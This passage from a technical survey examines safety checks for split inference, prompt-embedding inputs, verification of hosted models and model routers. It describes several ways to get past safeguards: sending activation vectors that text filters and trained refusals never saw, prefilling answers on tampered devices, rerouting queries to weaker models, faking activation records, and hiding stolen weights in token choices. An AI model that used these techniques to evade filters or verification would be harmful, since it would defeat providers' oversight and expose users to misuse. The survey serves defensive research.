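A filter on the provider's servers normally reads the prompt before the model runs, but under split inference it doesn't receive the prompt. If the model is split at only one point, the filter can still read the answer, but in Cunningham's arrangement it can read neither the prompt nor the answer.

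Trained refusals remain only partly effective in this setup. When the device runs the last step, it chooses every token, so a tampered device can prefill the answer, just as a tampered drafting device can. The user can also retrain the weights stored on the device.

The server also can't assume that the activations came from text. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so text prompts of n tokens can produce at most 32,000ⁿ, or about 2¹⁵ⁿ, different sets of activations. After a few layers, each token is represented by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so the server could receive 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ⁿ different sets. Developers train refusals on text, and therefore on a tiny fraction of what a device could send, but the model will still compute an answer for the rest.

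### Prompt embeddings in ordinary serving software

The same issue exists even when the layers aren't split. The serving program vLLM has an option to accept "prompt embeddings". The caller looks up the vectors for the prompt and sends them instead of text, as if the model were split before its first layer. According to vLLM's documentation, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a model can also process vectors that match no token in its vocabulary.

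In one of vLLM's two interfaces, the caller supplies everything that usually surrounds a prompt, including the system message and the markers that separate speakers. In the other, the server adds the markers, and callers can place vectors inside individual chat messages. The server therefore controls the conversation's structure, but a text filter still can't read the parts that arrive as vectors.

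The page's instructions end with a warning: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" The stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. Restricting the flag to trusted users is also sound advice for protecting the model's refusals, although the warning isn't about them.

Earlier vLLM documentation had no such warning. In November 2025 the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2025-62164*, which describes a flaw in vLLM versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1. The server loaded callers' vectors without sufficient validation, so malformed data could corrupt its memory, crash it and potentially let an attacker run code on it. After the fix, vLLM added the warning and documented the feature as one that operators must switch on.

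That repair only disabled the feature by default, and versions before 0.13.0 remained vulnerable wherever an operator enabled it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). In August 2026, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE listed a further flaw in the later safeguard, *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), which is fixed in version 0.26.0. To protect memory, the server now also caps the expanded size of compactly encoded vectors at 2 gibibytes by default, because a few hundred bytes of them can expand to hundreds of gibibytes, as vLLM's *Security* page explains.

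The later safeguards check the form and size of the vectors but not their meaning. NVIDIA's serving framework Dynamo has the same gap. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, Dynamo's front end validates the encoding and size of the data and skips tokenization. If a request contains both text and embeddings, Dynamo ignores the text. An operator who relies on a text filter should therefore reject any request that includes embeddings. Embedding input is also off by default in Dynamo.

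NVIDIA presents the option as a way to protect sensitive data, since the text becomes vectors before it reaches the server. But unmodified embeddings offer almost no protection from the server's operator, because the server holds the same lookup table and can find the row that matches each vector.

### How much of the prompt the server can recover

Running some layers on the device makes it harder to recover tokens from their activation vectors, because each vector then mixes in information from earlier tokens. Cunningham trained a small network to guess each token from its vector, using about 880 examples, and tested it on 221 others.

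| Layers on the device before the cut | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

Results varied by about ±10% between runs. The fall from 59% to 35% is probably real, but the variation is too large to rank the settings in between. Cunningham describes the figures as a lower bound, because the attacker had little training data and treated each position separately. Guessing only common tokens would have scored about 3% to 5%.

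The figures also assume that the server doesn't have the weights of the device's layers. Mistral 7B is public, so the user would have to train a private version of those layers to make this true.

Fan and Wang dropped that assumption and gave the server the whole model. Their method searches for input vectors that would produce the activations the server received, then takes the nearest token to each. They tested it on ten models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, using general questions and medical consultations, with five blocks of layers on the device. The server recovered more than 98% of the tokens in nearly all cases. The lowest figure was about 92%, for the smallest Falcon model on medical text. The server's access to all the weights probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, though Fan and Wang's attack is also much stronger.

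*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) indicates that hiding some of a model's weights isn't enough to keep prompts private. It covers systems such as Petals, in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The attacker knew only the layers it hosted, but could send its own prompts through the system and observe the activations that reached it. With unlimited queries and some sample text, it reconstructed over 90% of other people's prompts. With few queries and no sample text, it typically still reconstructed more than 50%.

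That attacker could query the same first layers its victims used, but a server can't query layers that exist only on one user's device. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) studied this case in *From Prompts to Responses*. The device held the model's first and last layers, fine-tuned on private data, and the server knew only the public originals of those layers. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the originals were good substitutes. The server could feed its own final activations into the public last layers to estimate the answer, then refine its estimates of the prompt and the answer together. On a combined measure of prompt and answer recovery, the attack scored between 0.80 and 0.985 across three models and three datasets, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for one earlier method. Keeping the last step on the device therefore avoids sending the text to the server, but doesn't reliably prevent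 the server from recovering it.

A single recovery percentage can overstate or understate how much private text an attack exposes. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, ran the same attack on GPT-2 with three kinds of text. It recovered every token of clinical notes generated from templates, 65% of source code and 63% of Wikipedia text. In a separate experiment, a stronger attack recovered 94% of the tokens but only 14% of the 32-token passages without error. Under one defence, the attacker recovered fewer than 1.5% of passages exactly but still recovered between 48% and 66% of the names in the passages. Politis and Pappas conclude that a privacy claim should specify the attacker, the data and the scoring rule, and identify the attacks that nobody tried.

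### The leak is also what a check would read

A provider that wants to stop misuse could use these attacks to reconstruct the prompt, then run an ordinary text filter on it. If it has a copy of the device's layers, it could also run the recovered tokens through them and compare the result with the activations it received. A close match would show that the activations came from that text, rather than being vectors that correspond to no sentence. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because tampering, noise or a reconstruction error could cause it.

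This would defeat the purpose of the split, because the provider would end up with the user's words. It would also be slow. Fan and Wang's method took about seven minutes per prompt for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on one consumer graphics card.

A classifier that reads activations directly is much faster. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small classifiers, with 12.6 million weights, to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, were 99% on one dataset and 83% and 84% on two others. Guard models over a thousand times larger score about the same. These results are good evidence that harmful prompts can be recognised from activations. But the activations came from ordinary text prompts processed by an honest machine, so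 the results don't show how well the classifiers work when a device sends vectors that no text would produce.

Anything a classifier detects about the prompt is something the server has learned. A defence that removed all information about the prompt from the activations would disable the classifier and also leave the server's layers nothing to base an answer on. Fan and Wang observed this when they added random noise. On the smallest Qwen model, moderate noise left the attacker with about 95% precision on general questions. Noise at ten times that level cut precision to 4% but made the model's answers useless.

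They also designed more selective noise, which in one example garbled the reconstructed prompt while the model still answered the original question sensibly. This suggests a possible compromise in which the server can identify the subject of a request but not its wording. A classifier might work on these noisy activations if it were trained on them. The compromise would still reveal sensitive facts, because a provider that can detect a request about weapons could use the same technique to detect one about an illness.

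Some privacy measures interfere with classifiers more directly. Cunningham suggests changing the cut from session to session, so that an attacker needs a separate reconstruction model for each cut. A classifier on the incoming activations would also need a separate version for each cut. The provider can avoid this by running the classifier on a fixed layer further into its own part of the model. This also makes fabrication harder, since the device no longer sets the classifier's input directly. Cunningham's advice to fine-tune the device's layers privately is harder to reconcile with safety checks, because the provider then doesn't know the complete model that produces the answer, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Guardrails under homomorphic encryption, such as *HE-Guardrail* (2026), are meant to avoid the conflict between privacy and safety checks by computing the check on data the server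 can't read.

### Where to place the check

The table compares four placements. The last three can't protect a user from a dishonest server, because that server runs them.

| Placement | What the check reads | Protection of the user | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | Prompt and answer as text | Partial | None if the user can alter the device |
| Classifier on activations at the server | Vectors | None against a dishonest server | Partial |
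| Filter on output text at the server | The answer, if the server produces it | None against a dishonest server | Good, but without the prompt |
| Server accepts only tokens | The whole conversation | None against a dishonest server | All the provider's usual checks |

A check on the device has access to the most information but is the least able to constrain the user. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes a small local classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model, and compares seven designs for accuracy and speed. Such a filter suits an employer who controls the staff's devices, or a user who wants protection from jailbreak text in a pasted document. Checking the answer on the device can also catch a hostile command from a dishonest server, but it can't establish that the intended model produced the answer. Cunningham notes that a malicious server could return corrupted activations,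 and that defending against this would require cryptographic proof of the computation or a second provider to repeat it.

A filter on output text is the best misuse check that keeps the prompt on the device. It reads the words the user will receive, so it doesn't matter whether the activations came from a real sentence. But it can miss answers that are harmful only in light of the question. It also requires the server to pick the tokens, which rules out designs that keep the last step on the device. A classifier on activations complements the filter well because it can partly make up for the missing prompt, but there is too little evidence that it works against tampered devices for a provider to rely on it alone.

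If the server accepts only tokens, it can again run every check that needs text, and it must compute every layer itself. The case for this design rests more on logic than on experiment, since vectors that the server looks up itself must correspond to tokens. Accepting only tokens also closes the route by which malformed embeddings reached vLLM's memory. However, it lets the provider read everything.

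The right placement depends on who has the weights. Cunningham's users could download Mistral 7B and run it on rented hardware with no checks, so a filter on the server would prevent little misuse, and the users lose nothing by hiding their text. When a provider keeps its weights secret, users can get the model's answers only from its servers. If such a provider fears misuse, it should accept only tokens from the public and take activations only from devices whose owners it trusts.

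## Hosted models: checking that the host runs the model it claims

Most people use large models through a company that runs or resells them, so a model's trained refusals protect users only if the company runs the model it claims, with unmodified weights and no hidden system prompt. A host has reasons to cheat, since it can save money by running a smaller model or rounding the weights to fewer bits, and it can use a hidden prompt to make the model advertise a product.

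### An audit of unofficial endpoints

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries that the official provider doesn't serve, and don't disclose where their answers come from. The team collected the addresses of such services from the code behind papers at two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that called them. They found 17 services and 187 research papers that relied on them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

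The detailed tests ran from September to December 2025 and covered 24 endpoints, one for each of eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three of the services. The auditors couldn't look inside the servers, so they used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and measures the distance between its answers and those of known models. At 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. At three more, the right model was closest, but the distance was over 1.25 times the official endpoint's. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

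In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so error alone doesn't explain the 11 mismatches. Not every mismatch was a downgrade. At one service, the model listed as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5.

A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee faithful service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

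For safety, the auditors tried four kinds of jailbreak on three of the models, and another model gave each answer a harmfulness score. The scores departed from the official baseline in both directions:

| Model and attack | Harmful requests in the test | Official score | Unofficial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, request spelled backwards | 100 | 0.90 | about 0.67 (all three services) |
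| Gemini 2.5 Flash, request spelled backwards | 50 | 0.95 | about 0.82 (all three services) |
| GPT-5-mini, request in Base64 code | 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 (one service) |
| GPT-5-mini, request in Base64 code | 50 | 0.01 | 0.05 (one service) |

Each increase amounts to about two fully harmful answers, which is too few to support a conclusion. The large decreases don't show that the unofficial endpoints were safer, because a model has to decode a reversed request before it can comply, and one with its reasoning cut short may fail to decode it. A researcher who measured Gemini's safety through such a service would underestimate the risk of the official model.

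Some hosts of open models also run them incorrectly, sometimes by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Moonshot AI of companies that host its Kimi K2 model. Some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's. Fingerprinting is a coarse check for such errors, and a service can switch models after passing it. Someone who has the model's weights can run a better check.

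### Replaying an answer in one pass

A verifier doesn't have to generate an answer again to check it. It can process all the tokens in one pass, as the target model does with drafts in speculative decoding. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a server processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way. Replay works as follows:

1. The host and the client agree on a specification. It names the weights, the number format, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the seed, a number that determines all the random draws.
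2. The host answers. In some schemes it also sends a short record of its activations.
3. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model runs the prompt and the answer through it in one pass.
4. The verifier compares its own activations or token choices with the host's and computes a score for the difference.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the verifier flags the host.

The client, or anyone the client trusts, can act as the verifier and replay only a sample of the answers. If the verifier replays a random 1% of answers and the host tampers with 100, the chance of replaying at least one tampered answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sampling therefore works well against a host that cheats constantly to save money, but poorly against one that alters a single command for one victim.

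Replay may also detect a problem only after an agent has run a command, when all the customer can do is stop using the host. To make replay an enforcement point, the harness would have to hold each tool call until the check passes, and block the call if the verifier doesn't respond.

### Why rounding rules out an exact match

Honest hosts running the same model can get slightly different numbers, so a check can't require an exact match. Computers round after every operation, which means the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such operations, and the differences occasionally change which token it chooses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights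 gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always took the most probable token.

Willison (2025), summarising research by Thinking Machines, says the main cause of variation between runs is the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Software that keeps this order fixed can remove the variation as long as the model, program and chip stay the same, and a verifier with an identical setup could then require an exact match. But hosts use many kinds of chips and programs, so a general check needs a tolerance, and it works only if the variation among honest hosts is smaller than the changes the check is meant to catch.

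### Comparing activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that rounding disturbs large activations less than small ones. Once every 32 tokens, the host takes the vector from the model's last layer and selects the 128 values with the largest magnitudes. It then finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, using whole numbers modulo a suitable number m to avoid rounding. The host sends m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients, which take 2 bytes each, whereas sending each value with its position would take 6. The record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full vectors of 32 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B.

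The verifier recomputes the vector and compares the large values. Each has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

The method made no errors in the experiments, which found a wide gap around that threshold. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When the host added a hidden system prompt, at least 67 exponents differed, even though the shortest of these prompts only told the model to praise tacos. When the host ran a different model, at least 125 differed.

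Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder for the method to detect than larger changes, and that its margin for 8-bit arithmetic is narrow. The difficulty with detecting fine-tuning is a serious safety problem because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR is more sensitive. The host and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than the activation vector has entries. The host sends the short vector Pa, where a is its activation vector. The verifier computes Pâ from its own vector â and measures the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖. Such random projections approximately preserve distances, so this approximates the distance between a and â.

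Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested detection of 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. They report detection as AUC, which measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Activation-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 from 2 output tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods such as TOPLOC.

Neither method can show where the text came from. A dishonest host could write any answer it liked, run the correct model over it once, and send a genuine record of the activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a host could do this with answers from a small model. The user would then get the small model's refusals, and every check would still pass. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a host still has to run the correct model, so it saves little. But one pass over a finished text is several times cheaper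 than generating it, which leaves some incentive to cheat.

### Comparing tokens

Token-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of words itself. Serving programs such as vLLM pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for every token and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is noise determined entirely by the seed. A verifier with the same seed can regenerate the noise and find the token with the highest total, which is the one the host should have returned. The verifier scores each position by subtracting the returned token's total from the highest total, and caps the result at a fixed maximum.

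Suppose the host returns a shell command, and at one position the verifier's totals are 7.10 for "test", 7.08 for "tests" and 2.30 for "publish". The score is 0 if the host returned "test", 0.02 if it returned "tests" and 4.80 if it returned "publish". Rounding could explain a score of 0.02, but not one of 4.80.

The experiments used three models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. Honest hosts and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Storing the key-value cache in 8 bits is a subtler change, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

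Token-DiFR needs so many tokens because even a misconfigured model often picks the right token more than 95% of the time, and a matching token provides no evidence. For small deviations, the verdict therefore applies to a batch of answers, not to any single answer. Mixed hardware makes detection harder. When the baseline was honest runs on two kinds of chip, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations restored good detection.

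The shared seed also makes evasion difficult. A simpler check averages how improbable the host's tokens are under the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a host running a 4-bit model can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. The client should choose the seed, because a host that chose it could generate answers under many seeds and return whichever it preferred.

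Many hosts don't let clients set a seed. Anyone can already spot-check a public model without one at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise, but a host could run the claimed model only on those requests. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, so it is still unknown whether a replay can distinguish the exact acceptance rule from a relaxed one.

### Checking without a rerun

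All of these methods require the verifier to run the model, which a phone or an ordinary office computer can't do. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rerun with a spot check. A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it, so nobody can substitute different data later. The host commits to the activations of every layer before the verifier chooses which layers and entries to inspect. The host then reveals those entries with proofs that they match the commitment, and the verifier recomputes them from the weights and checks that the values agree within a tolerance.

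For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, an answer took 10.2 seconds to generate. The host needed an extra 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of that time), and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds (0.12%) and no GPU.

The price is that detection depends on chance. If the verifier selects a tampered layer with probability p, a fraction ρ of that layer's entries is wrong, and the verifier samples k of them, it catches the host with a probability of at least about

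p · [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, this is 0.5 × 0.88, or 44%. The verifier inspects layers more often where tampering would affect the output most, but every layer must have some chance of being inspected. Otherwise, a host that knew the policy could tamper undetected with layers the verifier never inspects.

Across their set of attacks, Baser and colleagues detected 96%, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. For 4-bit weights, the figures were 90% and 62%. They designed several of the attacks to leave the last layer, the only one TOPLOC reads, nearly unchanged, and they did not compare their method with DiFR. They say their method doesn't prove the whole computation correct. It also depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who compromised that setup could forge commitments.

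A zero-knowledge proof gives a much stronger guarantee: it convinces a verifier that every step of a computation was correct while keeping chosen inputs secret, which can include the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove one pass of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. Ong and colleagues, who count the 803 seconds as checking time, extrapolate to 23 days and 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, assuming a separate proof for each token. A single proof over the finished text, as in replay, might take far less time, but even one 803-second proof takes about 8,000 times as long as the host's extra work under TensorCommitments.

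The timings in the table are Baser and colleagues' figures for the same Llama 2 model.

| Method | Host's extra work | Verifier's work | Does the verifier need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None | One pass of the model | Yes |
| Activation-DiFR | A small projection | One pass of the model | Yes |
| TOPLOC | 141 ms | 81 ms, with a graphics processor | Yes |
| TensorCommitments | 98.6 ms | 12 ms | Yes |
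| zkLLM | 803 s | About 4 s | No |

Token-DiFR is the best default when the model is public and the client has access to suitable hardware, because it adds no work for the host and checks the choice of tokens. Activation-DiFR is a useful addition when the client must reach a verdict from only a few tokens. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using only when the weights must stay secret and the client can wait for an answer.

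### Models that strangers run in pieces

Systems such as Petals spread a public model's layers over volunteers' computers. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the client only turns the prompt into vectors and picks each output token. Each token passes through all the volunteers' computers in turn, so any volunteer could alter any answer.

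Replay works well when volunteers each run some of a model's layers. A verifier can take the activations that one volunteer received, run that volunteer's layers, and compare the result with what the volunteer sent on. This requires only the weights for those layers, so another volunteer who has them can do the check. Identifying the volunteer at fault requires a reliable record of what each volunteer received and sent, because an honest volunteer who receives corrupted activations will pass on corrupted results.

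The tolerance is a bigger problem when several participants run the model than with a single host. In November 2026, Shi and colleagues found that tolerance-based checks could miss small tampering by one participant or fail to identify who did it. They conclude that a check has to account for how deviations spread from one participant to the next instead of testing each stage alone.

A verifier should therefore replay some requests through the entire model and compare the final output, as well as checking individual stages. Designers should set the allowed deviation according to how it could change the answer, as well as how much honest machines differ. Requiring all machines that run a given block of layers to use the same chips and repeatable software would allow a tighter tolerance. When a check fails, the client should resend the request through different volunteers before excluding anyone,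 since the check may have identified the wrong volunteer.

### What a passed check leaves open

Replay shows that the agreed computation ran, but not that the model is safe. If a jailbreak works on the agreed model, the harmful answer will replay perfectly, and so will the output of a model whose developer trained a flaw into it. A check at the host also can't detect whether a router alters a correct answer afterwards, so the verifier should replay the text that the user received.

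Replay mainly helps honest users, because a user who wants a model without refusals and a host willing to supply one have no reason to run it. A developer that licenses its weights to hosts could demand logs and replay them itself, but a dishonest host could leave out the incriminating conversations.

The most serious practical limit of replay is that it requires the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can replay a public model, but only the provider, or an auditor it trusts, can replay a secret one. The same applies to a system prompt that the host keeps confidential. People who buy GPT-5 from an unofficial service therefore can't use replay. They must rely on fingerprinting, unless the provider itself offers some other proof of what ran, such as attested hardware.

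### Detecting the theft of weights

A provider that checks its own servers already has the weights needed for replay. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to detect an intruder who controls one of those servers and smuggles the weights out inside ordinary-looking answers. A gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server then replays a random sample, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

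The method works by restricting the choice of tokens an intruder can use to hide data. An intruder who can pick any token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 can convey up to 17 bits with each one. When the seed is known, an honest server would nearly always produce one particular token, and rounding can explain only a few alternatives. To stay undetected, an intruder has to hide the data in the choice among those few tokens.

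For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information that an intruder could hide in the model's answers to below 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which slows theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the verification server is honest, that nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the server will replay, and that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as stealing a disk. Each extra token that the check excuses as rounding lets the intruder hide more information.

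## Services that choose which model answers a request

Many services openly choose which model answers each request, unlike a host that cheats its customers by secretly swapping models. These services save money by sending simple questions, which don't need the most expensive model, to a cheaper one. Engineers call the program that makes this choice a router, though it does a different job from the API routers that relay requests to a provider.

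In the simplest design, a classifier reads the request q and estimates the probability P(q) that a strong model would answer it better than a weak one. The service uses the strong model when P(q) is at least α, a threshold the operator sets. Raising α sends more requests to the weak model and lowers the bill. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the service tries a more expensive one only if it judges the answer inadequate. A phone that handles easy requests itself and passes hard ones to a server can use either design.

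These routers predict response quality or request difficulty, not whether a request is harmful. A harmful request can be short and simple, so a router built to save money may send it to a cheaper model that rarely refuses.

### The weakest model a user can reach

Suppose a careful model refuses 98% of a class of harmful requests, a lax model refuses 80%, and the router sends 70% of traffic to the lax model. For users who don't influence the routing, the average refusal rate is 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 80% = 85.4%. A user who can influence it will choose the lax model every time and face a refusal rate of 80%.

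Even 80% may be too optimistic, because the refusal rate of the weakest model a user can reach is only an upper limit on protection against misuse. A user who can send the same request to both models fails only when both refuse. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, both would refuse 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4% of requests. The rate stays at 80% only if the lax model answers everything the careful one would answer.

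The gap between real models can be much wider. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B on 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 direct requests and four jailbreak versions of each. It reports 10.4 for GPT-4o and 76 for Mixtral, apparently the percentages of prompts that succeeded. If a router split these prompts evenly and at random between the two models, about 43% would succeed, compared with 76% for a user who always reached Mixtral.

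Users can often change models without fooling a classifier. Many services offer a menu of models, and some switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically moves subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro messages. To state its guarantee honestly, a provider has to test every model users can reach in these ways.

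### Whether outsiders can influence the classifier

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested four open-source routers by adding specially chosen text to ordinary queries. When the attacker knew how the router worked, the added text redirected between 73% and 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model. When the attacker could practise only on a different router, the rate was usually lower, falling to 16% in one case.

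The same additions worked on commercial services to varying degrees. They moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries to another model at Unify, but 15% to 21% at NotDiamond in the main test. At OpenRouter, some additions moved every query to a more expensive model and others had no effect. The services may have changed since then.

These results are good evidence that outsiders can influence routers, but weaker evidence of a safety problem. The main experiments pushed queries towards the strong model, which raises the victim's costs or gets the attacker a better answer. An attacker who wants a harmful answer would usually push queries towards the weak model instead.

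Zhang and colleagues treat that case, in which the user is the attacker, as a separate threat. In the other two threats they describe, an intermediary alters an honest user's request to raise costs or lower quality. They found existing routers vulnerable, especially to attacks that raise costs. They also cite a news report that a short addition to a harmful GPT-5 request sent the request to a faster and less secure model, which answered. This is a single reported case, but it is the closest to the example above.

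Their own detector identified known rerouting attacks with over 99% accuracy, with false alarms averaging below 2.5%. But an attacker who knows about a detector can adapt. Shafran and colleagues tried a filter that looks for unnatural text, and in one test it caught 97% of altered queries with 3% false alarms. After they changed the attack to produce more natural text, the filter caught none at the same setting. A provider should therefore assume that some users can choose which model answers them.

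### ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to a more careful model

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 to choose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts.

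Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing had begun, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The system chose a model for each message, switched only temporarily, and named the active model when a user asked. The Decoder pointed out that users could learn of a switch only by asking, and that the tests covered "sensitive or emotional topics", a broader category than acute distress.

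The case for this kind of routing is strong when users aren't trying to defeat it. People in distress rarely want a worse answer, so the service's average performance matters more than that of its weakest model. Suppose a slower, more careful model handles 98% of sensitive messages well and a faster one handles 80%. If a classifier recognises 95% of these messages and sends them to the careful model, the overall rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%. The provider pays for the slower model only where it is likely to help.

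Another option is to improve the default model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to the default model had cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. A similar cut in the lax model's failures would raise its success rate from 80% to between 93% and 96%. Routing gives the better average in the example, but improving the model also protects people whose distress the classifier misses. The two measures work well together, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that month that its router was already directing sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models.

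ChatGPT has since stopped routing most ordinary requests by difficulty. As late as June 2026, the fast Instant mode could switch to Thinking for complex tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that this switching was ending for Plus and Pro subscribers, but added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes." OpenAI's help page repeated the safety exception in mid-October, but the late-November version omits it, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches for safety. Business customers still have a setting that lets Instant use additional thinking automatically.

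When a user selects GPT-6 in ChatGPT, GPT-6 Sol now answers at every level from Instant to Extra High. The level changes how long the model thinks but not which weights it uses. This may narrow the safety gap between fast and slow answers, but a provider still needs to measure refusals at each level because thinking time can affect them.

### Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model

Some services in 2026 send suspicious requests to a less capable model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The model is trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, while a classifier checks for signs of cyberattacks and sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, and the user is notified. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) describes the same fallback for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and criticises the classifier for flagging legitimate development work.

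Anthropic uses a similar system for Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag a biology request, Claude normally runs it again on Opus 5. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

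The weakest-model calculation assumes that harmful answers from both models are equally useful to an attacker. Let r be a model's refusal rate and u the usefulness of its harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker gains most from the reachable model with the highest value of (1 − r) · u. If the careful model's answers have a usefulness of 1 and the lax model's only 0.05, the value is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the careful model and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the lax one, so the careful model is more dangerous even though it refuses far more often.

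The attacker then tries to avoid the switch, and the guarantee depends on how many dangerous requests the classifier misses and on the fallback model remaining much less capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows how the use of fallbacks changes over time. Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback, but Opus 5.5 is more capable and passes risky ones to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract either model's internal reasoning, rather than sending them to a fallback.

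Much of the disruption falls on legitimate users. Anthropic tells people to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity work and doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. Other people's text can also cause a switch. Origin, a company that examined the system, notes that the classifiers score the surrounding context as well as the request. An outsider could therefore plant suspicious text in a project file to switch an honest developer's agent to another model. This would help the attacker if that model were easier to redirect with hidden instructions.

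Anthropic's notice and label show users when such a switch has happened. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The label also helps with verification, because a client must know which model produced an answer to replay it.

### Models on a phone and on a server

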